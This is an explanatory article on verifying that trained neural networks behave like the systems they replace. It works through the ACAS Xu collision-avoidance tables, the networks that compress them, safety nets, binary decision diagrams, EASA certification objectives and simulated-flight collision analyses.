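# Checking whether a trained model behaves like the system it replaces

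## What is compared, and what a check can promise

A trained model often takes over a job from an explicit system. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when and how to turn away from other traffic. Its designers computed the advice in advance, by optimization, and stored it in a very large table. To save memory, researchers then trained a set of neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks have to give the same advice as the table, so somebody has to check them against it.

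The reference system is the table, controller, rule set or older model whose outputs serve as the standard. In this example it is the table, and the networks are the replacement model. The operational domain is the set of inputs the system has to handle, here the distances, headings and speeds at which two aircraft can meet. A disagreement is an input in that domain on which the two outputs differ by more than the tester allows.

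Checking a model is much easier with a reference. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recalls that Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short program computed factorials. He could do this because the factorial has an exact mathematical definition. Recognizing a cat in a photograph has no such definition, so for most trained models nobody can even state what full correctness means, let alone prove it. A replacement model can be checked against the old system, which determines an answer for every input. For this reason, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes equivalence to an older network as comparatively easy to formalize.

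### Notions of equivalence

A replacement model g is exactly equivalent to a reference system f if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the operational domain D. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls this strict equivalence and notes that it is often too strong a requirement. Even two copies of the same model can fail it when they run on different hardware. In *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing*, Yoo, Roy and colleagues (2026) moved a trained model, which reconstructs pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger, from a workstation to a small embedded computer. All 310 test outputs differed at the byte level, but the error on any test case rose by at most about nine millionths of a percentage point, too little for an operator of a heat exchanger to notice.

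ε-equivalence allows for such differences. It requires ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in D, where the bars stand for some measure of distance, such as the largest gap in any single output. Top-1 equivalence requires only that f and g rank the same output first on every x in D. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend ε-equivalence for models that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for models that choose between classes.

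Whether the tester compares scores or choices matters, because two systems can agree on one and not the other. Suppose the reference gives two options the scores (0.51, 0.49) and the replacement gives them (0.49, 0.51). Each score has moved by only 0.02, so the pair passes any tolerance above that, but the systems choose different options, and an aircraft could turn right instead of left. Scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) lead to the same choice even though they are 0.48 apart. If each score is guaranteed to move by less than ε, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only where the reference's highest score leads by at least 2ε, since that score could fall by almost ε while another rises by almost ε.

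ε-equivalence has another weakness, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out: it need not be transitive. If each of ten successive releases stays within 0.01 of the one before, the tenth can still be almost 0.1 away from the original. Exact and top-1 equivalence do carry over from one replacement to the next.

A weaker notion requires agreement on a stated fraction of inputs rather than on every x. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures this as average top-1 agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which both systems rank the same answer first. To generalize beyond those test inputs, the tester also has to specify how likely each input is, because a fraction of an infinite set has no meaning unless its members are weighted.

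Closed-loop equivalence compares whole runs of systems whose outputs affect the inputs they receive next. From every permitted starting state, the two systems must follow paths that stay within a tolerance of each other or, in a looser version, must both meet the same requirement, such as never colliding. Close agreement at each step does not guarantee closed-loop equivalence. Suppose the replacement pushes a vehicle off the reference's course by ε at every step, always in the same direction. If the vehicle's dynamics multiply any existing deviation by 1.1 per step, the total exceeds 1,100ε after 50 steps, but if they multiply it by 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε.

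### Three ways to check

In differential testing, a method from software engineering, the tester runs both systems on the same inputs and treats any difference as a possible fault. This requires a supply of inputs and a reference system that still runs. It does not require labels, because the reference supplies the expected answers, or access to the inside of either system. The result is a list of inputs on which the two systems disagree and, if the tester drew the inputs at random, an estimate of how often that happens. When the domain is small enough, the tester can run every possible input. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) compares a small binary neural network, whose D inputs can each be only −1 or +1, with a Petri net, a formal step-by-step model of the same computation, and finds no difference on any of the 2^D possible inputs. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as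 the domain grows. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take more than half a million years to run at a million tests a second.

Equivalence verification compares systems by proof, whereas differential testing runs them. It needs the weights of any network involved, a mathematical description of the reference, and a stated input set and notion of equivalence. Eleftheriadis and colleagues translate both networks into logical formulas over the same input variables and add the statement that the outputs differ. They give the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If no values do, the networks are equivalent. If some do, the solver typically returns them, including an input on which the networks disagree.

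How far to trust the answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one always finds either a proof or a real counterexample, given enough time. An SMT solver can be both, but Eleftheriadis and colleagues could not scale the method to the networks commonly used to recognize handwritten digits. No known method is fast on every pair of networks.

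Many faster methods are sound but not complete. They compute an outer bound on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs at once. The bound contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. For example, two identical networks might both return x, for x between 0 and 1. A method that bounds each network separately finds that each output lies between 0 and 1, and therefore that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This is correct but too loose to show that the networks agree, even though the real difference is 0. The verifier must either split the region into smaller pieces and try again or return "unknown", which does not mean that the networks differ.

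A proof also covers only the object it is about. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that a trained network matches its target on samples, that a controller extracted from the network is exactly equivalent to the target, and that this equivalence transfers back to the network. The paper proves the second claim for inputs of any length. The third needs further assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that finite experiments alone do not establish them. Similarly, a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of a chip.

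A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases with expected answers, which a team reruns at every change. The old system does not need to be running, because its results are already on file. The suite returns a pass or a fail for each case, and a comparison with the previous results shows any negative flips, which are cases that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. The expected answers can be saved outputs of the old system. Yoo and colleagues did this in their heat-exchanger service, where a restarted process had to reproduce archived outputs before it could answer requests. All twelve replacement processes in their fault tests passed, each in under five seconds. A suite usually gives no estimate of how often the new system will fail in use, because people choose the cases deliberately, often ones that caused trouble before.

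### What a clean test run proves

Most replacements have too many inputs to test them all, and many are too large for a proof. The evidence then comes from a sample of inputs, often one with no mismatches. We can calculate exactly how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the true disagreement rate, the probability that a randomly drawn input produces a disagreement. If n inputs are drawn independently, the probability that they all show agreement is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). For any small δ, this probability is at most δ if p is ln(1/δ)/n or larger. So after a run with no disagreements, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. The confidence describes the test procedure, meaning that a system whose disagreement rate is at or above the bound would pass at most one time in 20.

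*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact form, N = ln(δ)/ln(1 − p), to size tests for software that estimates shoppers' ages. At 95% confidence, supporting a failure rate below 5% takes about 60 tests without a failure, a rate below 0.5% takes about 600, and a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500. A rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates that a rate of 1 in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect, since going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of tests by 2.3.

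One disagreement raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. If the team then repairs the model and reruns the same inputs, a clean result proves very little, because the team already knew those inputs when it made the repair. The team needs a fresh sample to check the repaired model.

Proof can also be combined with sampling. Suppose a verifier proves agreement everywhere except in a region that receives a fraction w of the inputs. The tester then has to sample only inside that region, and Ray and Thakkar show that this multiplies the number of tests needed by w. If w is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs three million runs instead of three billion.

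All of this holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires the probability of generating a test case to equal the probability that the same case occurs in real operation. The paper calls that set of probabilities the operational profile. Suppose a replacement disagrees with its reference in every encounter of some unusual kind, and such encounters make up 1 in 10,000 of the test inputs. A run of 3,000 tests will show no disagreements about 74% of the time, and the resulting bound of 1 in 1,000 on the disagreement rate will be correct for inputs like those tested. If the operator then moves the system to a region where a tenth of encounters are of that kind, it will disagree a tenth of the time.

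The draws may also not be independent. Three thousand consecutive readings from one flight are too similar to count as 3,000 separate draws. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues took equal numbers of test subjects from each year of age between 12 and 17. They offer their sample sizes only as a rule of thumb, because real software will not fail equally often at every age.

A tester can also search deliberately for inputs on which the model and the system it replaces disagree. As Ray and Thakkar put it, a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate meets a required bound. A search that finds no counterexample does not bound the rate either, because the tester did not draw the inputs at random.

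### Agreement and correctness

None of these checks shows that either system is right. If the collision-avoidance table gives bad advice in an encounter, a network that copies the table perfectly gives the same bad advice and passes. If the network gives better advice there, the check counts it as a disagreement.

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity (how well the student matches the teacher) from generalization (how well it performs on new data), and note that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could never outperform it. When they trained an image classifier to imitate another of identical design, more imitation data raised agreement with the teacher but lowered accuracy on the test set. With a stronger teacher, built from three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. *On the Generalization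 vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports no statistically significant correlation between a student's score and its agreement with the teacher for small language models on mathematical problems.

If two classifiers choose different answers on a fraction d of a set of inputs, their accuracies on that set differ by at most d. Similar accuracy does not guarantee agreement, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. High agreement is weak evidence of successful copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, even though neither copied the other. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues measure,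 as a baseline, how well the teacher agrees with a student of an unrelated teacher.

When a model disagrees with the system it replaces, someone has to find out which is wrong, and it may be neither. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine exam-style questions on which automatic grading had marked every attempt by a leading model as wrong. On three benchmarks built from public sources, the physicists blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution gave the equivalent √6P/18. A weaker model would presumably have had more real errors among its failures, so the proportion will not hold for every replacement.

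A second model may not settle such cases reliably, because language models can agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. Where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A replacement trained on its reference's outputs is even more likely to repeat the reference's mistakes.

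## A collision-avoidance table replaced by neural networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to succeed the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today. The ACAS Xu table has a finite number of entries, so anyone with both the table and the networks can compare them entry by entry, which makes this replacement easier to check than most. Even so, some published results show the networks performing as well as the table in simulation, while others show them disagreeing with it on as many as 43% of turns.

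### The table and its size

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe an encounter by seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, measured the same way
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
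- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They penalized collisions and disruptive alerts, then used dynamic programming, which calculates the score of an action from the scores available in the states it can lead to. In its general form the calculation is

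Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the score of action a in state s, r is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The advisory is the action with the highest score.

A real encounter rarely matches a stored state exactly, so the system uses the nearest one. Because its sensors are imprecise, the system considers several likely states, weights their scores by how likely each state is, and picks the advisory with the highest weighted total. This calculation requires the scores themselves as well as the winning advisory.

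Dynamic programming produced a table with hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing states in areas where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take more than 2 GB. A modern computer can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues targeted hardware already in service. They judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough for it.

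### Forty-five networks

Julian and colleagues began with a single large network of about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 MB. Ordinary training, which minimizes squared error, reproduced the table's scores well but matched its turns only 72% to 74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close. They then increased the penalty for errors that lowered the best score or raised one of the others, and agreement on turns rose to between 90% and 94%. Over the whole table, the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states.

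This network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. To speed it up, the team divided the table by previous advisory (five values) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained one small network on each of the 45 parts. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and returns five scores, and only one network runs for any given state. The versions later researchers have used have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and take about 53 KB each, so the whole set again needs about 2.4 MB. The 2018 paper gives 45 neurons per layer.

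The evidence for the small networks came from 10 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table in control and 1.846 in 10,000, about 25% higher, with the first set of 45 networks. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that caused sudden jumps in the table's scores, which networks reproduce badly. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' outputs. They also trained the networks on the advisories that result after the designers' run-time adjustments to the scores. With the final set of networks, the probability was 1.451 in 10,000, and they concluded that the networks perform as well as the table.

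That conclusion is reasonable for the average outcome in those encounters, but it does not show that the networks are safer. If every encounter counted equally, the two figures would correspond to about 1,472 and 1,451 near-collisions. A difference of 21 could easily be chance unless the two systems failed in almost exactly the same encounters. Similar collision rates also don't imply similar advice. In one of the paper's examples, the network turned the aircraft the opposite way from what the table advised and avoided a near-collision. Later analyses of the networks in simulated flight found collisions.

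### Agreement where it matters

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the table by running them on its entries. The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn.

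An overall average would hide this, because in most states the aircraft has no need to turn. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, report that about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" when the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away. The first of Boniol and colleagues' five networks agreed with the table on 97.76% of clear states and 57.44% of turns. With a 95:5 mix, its overall agreement would be

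0.95 × 97.76% + 0.05 × 57.44% = 95.7%

A system that never advised a turn would score 95%, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. Half of the network's disagreements would fall in the 5% of states where the table advises a turn. When the intruder is closer than 5,000 feet, only 15% of the advisories are "clear of conflict". If the network's agreement rates for turns and for "clear of conflict" were the same there, overall agreement would be about 63%. A tester who uses agreement as the only measure of this system should at least report it separately for each advisory and range of distances.

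Some of the disagreement may reflect a change to the table after the networks were trained. Boniol and colleagues' table seems to be a different version from the one that Julian and colleagues compressed. It has nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while Julian and colleagues' table has 120 million in total, and it has ten values of the time to loss of vertical separation, while the networks cover nine. The comparison also counts a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn the same way as a right turn, and the choice of five networks was arbitrary. An operator who replaced the 2026 table with these networks would still get a different advisory in 30% to 43% of the states that call for a turn.

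### Rounding the inputs

A network accepts any real number as a distance or an angle, so nobody can run every possible input. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) avoid this problem by rounding each input to the nearest value on the table's grid before it reaches the network. The system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x), where f is the network and q is the rounding function. The network therefore receives only grid points, and a tester can run all of them.

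Julian and colleagues could not share their training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard trained new networks on a table generated with HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of the system. For one previous advisory and one vertical timing, their grid had 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 860,672 states. A network with five layers of 50 neurons processed all of these states in 0.38 seconds and matched the table's advisory in 96.87% of them. A network with seven layers of 100 neurons took 0.87 seconds and matched it in 98.54%. At the larger network's speed, processing the roughly 450 million states in the table that Boniol and colleagues used would take less than eight minutes.

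The test gives exact counts, with no sampling error, and a complete list of the disagreements, about 12,600 for the larger network. It can run on the same chip and software that will be used in flight, so it includes any rounding in the chip's arithmetic, which many proofs leave out. For one safety property of the larger network, running the 60 grid states that the property covers took 0.002 seconds, while ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes the calculations inside a network, needed 171 seconds. This comparison slightly favors the rounding method, because ReluVal's result covers every real-valued input in the region and applies to the network without rounding.

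Neighboring directions on this grid are nine degrees apart, so rounding can change an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees before the network receives it. Julian and colleagues thought their networks sometimes did better than the table because they varied smoothly between its grid points, and rounding removes that advantage. But the table also uses the nearest stored state, so rounding brings the network closer to the system it replaces. Rounding makes it possible to find the 12,600 disagreements but doesn't correct them.

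### Storing the exceptions

Once the designer knows in which states the network's answers differ from the table's, they can store the table's answers for those states in what Damour and colleagues call a safety net. If the current state is in the safety net, the system uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Damour and colleagues did not round the inputs. They wanted a guarantee for the continuous space between grid points, which they built in four steps:

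1. They divided the space into boxes whose corners are neighboring points of the table.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They tried to prove that the network can produce only advisories on that list anywhere in the box. A fast verifier called DeepPoly, which computes outer bounds on the network's outputs, went first. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, took the boxes that it left undecided.
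4. They put every box without a proof into the safety net.

To keep the check manageable, the researchers fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. For each of the three sets of networks, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the slower solvers took between 48 and 63 hours.

The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than exact agreement. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a proof means that the network gives that advisory throughout the box. In the others, the network may give any of the corner advisories at any point. For example, if one corner is "clear of conflict" and another is "weak left", either is allowed anywhere in the box. That is sensible for points in the middle, where the table has no entry, but the network can also pass while differing from the table near a corner.

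Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a simpler version, described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They round the inputs to a grid, run each network on every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. This requires no verifier. The result matches the table exactly at every grid point, but the check doesn't cover inputs between grid points, which get the advisory of the closest one. Whether those advisories match the original system's depends on how the original handles such inputs. Julian and colleagues state that it uses the nearest table entry, in which case the two systems agree everywhere if they round in the same way. Christensen and colleagues describe the original as interpolating between the scores of neighboring entries. If so, the advisories can differ between grid points, and the check would not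 detect it.

They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. The horizontal system has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight vertical timings and five previous advisories. Each network covers all combinations of 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, a total of 53,792 grid points. The vertical system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), each about 1.05 million bytes.

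| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

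The horizontal networks were wrong on 0.35% of 2,151,680 points, which gives about 7,500 exceptions, or fewer than 200 per network. The vertical networks were wrong on 2.23% of 17 times as many points, which gives about 814,000 exceptions, and these take up 99.4% of the memory. The average may again be misleading. In Christensen and colleagues' trials to choose a design, the median share of exceptions was 10 to 100 times lower for the vertical networks than for the horizontal ones, so a few poorly fitting vertical networks probably account for most of those exceptions.

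A less accurate network needs a larger safety net but leaves the combined system just as accurate. If the safety net grows large enough, the designer might as well have kept the table. Christensen and colleagues describe memory savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical, compared with a table-based ACAS X, which needs at least 4 GiB. The comparison is uneven because HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are reduced prototypes. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and ignores intruders beyond 56,000 feet, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots and distances up to about 85,000 feet.

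Both prototypes are small enough to do without a network. A plain list of the correct advisories, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. The outcome at full scale is less clear. They put the full horizontal grid at about 1.2 billion states for each of the 40 parts. If 0.35% of those states were exceptions, there would be 168 million exceptions in total, which would take more than 2 GB even at 13 bytes each. That is as much as the table that Julian and colleagues set out to replace. The real exception rate could be higher or lower, and Christensen and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of the size of a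 certified system.

### An exact alternative without a network

Boniol and colleagues store the table's advisories exactly, as a binary decision diagram. They number the possible values of each input and write those numbers in binary, which turns every state into a string of 30 bits. A decision tree could test the bits one at a time until it reached an advisory, but it might need a separate branch for each of about a billion strings. A binary decision diagram merges branches that are identical from some point on and omits tests that don't affect the advisory. These simplifications lose no information, so the diagram gives the same advisory as the table in every state.

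The savings depend on how regular the table is, and the ACAS Xu table is very regular because each advisory covers large connected regions of states. Boniol and colleagues exploit this regularity by numbering the values so that neighbors differ in only one bit. They also search for a good order in which to test the bits. Reordering the bits cut the diagram for the table that applies after a strong right turn from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They checked that every state has exactly one advisory and converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code. When they ran the code on every entry of the original tables, it reproduced them all.

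The table below compares the three representations. The memory figures cover one previous advisory. The times come from 10 million random states on a desktop computer, with a strong right turn as the previous advisory.

| | Memory | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs |

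The networks alone are the smallest, but their outputs differ from the table's. With a safety net added, they need at least 65 MB, a figure Boniol and colleagues take from earlier work that held one input fixed. The diagram's speed advantage was larger on small embedded computers. On one such board, the diagram took 7.4 microseconds on average and the networks took 514. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds, which matters because designers of flight systems must plan for the slowest case.

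The 944 MB table, however, stores a score for each advisory, while the diagram stores only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate the table's size on a comparable basis at about 94 MB, which is still more than 30 times the size of the diagram. Without the scores, the system also can't weigh the advisories against each other when its state is uncertain. Suppose the sensors leave two states equally likely. In one, a left turn scores 10 and a right turn 9. In the other, left scores 0 and right scores 5. The average scores are 5 for left and 7 for right, so the original system turns right. The diagram returns only "left" for one state and "right" for the other, which gives no basis for choosing.

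The same problem arises with several intruders, because the original system combines the scores for each of them. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder, and estimate that including the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The 2026 safety nets have the same limitation because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks only on which advisory is chosen. In both cases, the agreement is exact for a single state and a single intruder, which is only part of what the system must handle.

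An exact copy also lets researchers check the table itself. Other researchers had proposed ten safety properties for the networks and proved them for some of the 45. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten on the diagrams and found that four failed for at least one previous advisory. The original table violated the properties in the same states. Either the table gives bad advice in those states or the properties are wrong, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which.

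### What a regulator would accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper (Issue 02, 2024), which anticipates later rules and is not yet definitive guidance. The paper lists objectives for "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model will behave as intended. EASA asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" (LM-04), meaning a limit on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. It also asks the applicant to measure performance on test data (LM-09), verify the model against its requirements (LM-10), and show that it remains stable when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise (LM-12).

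EASA gives an example of a statistical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error rates in development and in operation is less than

√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. Each of Christensen and colleagues' horizontal networks has about 21,100 parameters and 53,792 training examples. If d is roughly equal to the number of parameters and δ is 0.05, the bound comes to 0.80. A network that made no mistakes in training could then, as far as the bound goes, be wrong on up to 80% of inputs in operation. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests bounds based on a large separate test set as an alternative.

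If the networks agree with the table at every grid point, no statistical estimate is needed. Christensen and colleagues argue that a full sweep leaves no unseen inputs on the grid, so the gap is exactly zero and LM-04 is met. They also argue that the sweep satisfies LM-10, because the table is the specification and the sweep checks every entry. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) had already built a certification argument for the 2021 safety net around a draft industry standard, and warned that parts of the argument might have to change when the standard was finished.

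The argument is strong for a finite grid, but it fits some of EASA's other expectations less well. For safety-related systems, EASA expects test data to share no points with the training data. Christensen and colleagues use the whole grid for both because they want the network to memorize the table. Separating the data usually serves to keep memorization from being mistaken for generalization, which is not a concern here. But the rule as written has no exception for memorization, so an applicant would presumably have to persuade EASA to allow one.

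Stability is harder to establish with a sweep. Christensen and colleagues count LM-12 as covered because they have checked every grid point, but a small sensor error can move an input across the boundary between two grid cells and change the advisory. The sweep shows only that the table's advisory would also have changed between those grid points.

EASA also asks applicants to verify that moving a model to its final hardware does not change its behavior. A safety net contains the exceptions found on one computer. If two scores are nearly tied, a different chip could reverse their order and create an exception that the net does not contain. The applicant can check for such exceptions by repeating the sweep on the flight hardware, which takes little compute for a grid of this size.

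The objectives are under revision. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of consultation, with comments due by August 12, 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present. According to Christensen and colleagues, it also splits LM-04 into a bound that the applicant provides in advance and a check of generalization afterwards. They argue that the sweep satisfies the check, but concede that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the bound requirement for large networks. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3", so the numbering and wording of the objectives could change. EASA is developing binding rules separately and opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, as AIN's *EASA opens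 first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported.

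## The same networks in simulated flight

The comparisons so far looked at one advisory at a time. In flight, the system issues an advisory every second, and each one changes where the aircraft will be when the network next runs. The states in an encounter therefore depend on one another and are not a random sample. If they were, a network that disagrees with its table in 1% of states would disagree at least once in 45% of 60-state encounters. In an actual encounter, a wrong turn can carry the aircraft into an area where the network is wrong again, or keep it there for many seconds. It can also do no harm, because the next advisory corrects it. The share of matching states does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have to analyze the network together with the motion of both aircraft.

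### A proof for imperfect copies

A network can disagree with its table fairly often and still keep two aircraft apart. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS that matched the tables' advisories 97.9% and 94.9% of the time. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used the verifier ReluVal to list every advisory a network could give anywhere in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. For both systems, the set never included a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The horizontal analysis covered 74.1 million cells and took ReluVal 227 processor-hours.

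The proof holds under narrow conditions. In the horizontal case, the intruder flew straight at 185 feet per second, and the aircraft carrying the system flew at 200 feet per second and turned at exactly the assumed rates. When the researchers allowed slightly different turn rates, the proof failed until they retrained the networks on a table that gives alerts more readily. The proof also failed when the intruder was as fast as the other aircraft.

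For VerticalCAS, a three-second delay in the pilot's response made collisions reachable. The network issued an advisory to descend while the pilot was still following an earlier one to climb, and then reversed the advisory. Preventing a second reversal made it possible again to prove that collisions were unreachable. Comparing single advisories would not have revealed this problem, which arises from their order.

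The analysis assumes the network could give any of a cell's advisories anywhere in that cell, so a failed proof of this kind doesn't show that the aircraft can really collide.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for real collisions with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, at every speed the networks cover. They started from the collisions and worked backwards:

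1. They divided all the near-collision states into boxes. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With five possible previous advisories and two vertical situations (the aircraft stay at the same altitude, or they are closing vertically), this made 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box, they calculated exactly which states one second earlier would have led there if the ownship had been following a given advisory.
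3. They ran the networks on those earlier states, rounded to the grid, and kept only the states in which a network really gives that advisory.
4. They repeated the process from the states they had kept. If none remained, no encounter could end in that box. If one of them lay more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, beyond the system's range, they had a complete path from a normal starting point to a collision.
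5. They replayed the path without rounding. If the aircraft still collided, the counterexample was real. If not, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually finds either a proof of safety or a real collision. The proof of safety covers only a system that rounds its inputs in flight, so the original networks could still cause a collision that the rounded system avoids.

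The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and that the sensors make no errors. It checks for collisions only once a second. These simplifications all favor the networks, so a proof that no collision occurs would be weak evidence of safety in real flights. A collision would be more informative, because neither a sensor error nor a slow pilot could explain it.

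### The collisions

The first attempt, which covered the full range of speeds, usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. The aircraft would have been safe without the system. Bak and Tran point out that developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them across many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

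In another case, the network turned a slow ownship as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the two aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. Better turns might also have prevented the collision. An ownship at 100 feet per second, the slowest speed covered, has at least 46 seconds before an intruder can cross the whole range, and a strong turn moves it about 1,900 feet sideways in 30 seconds.

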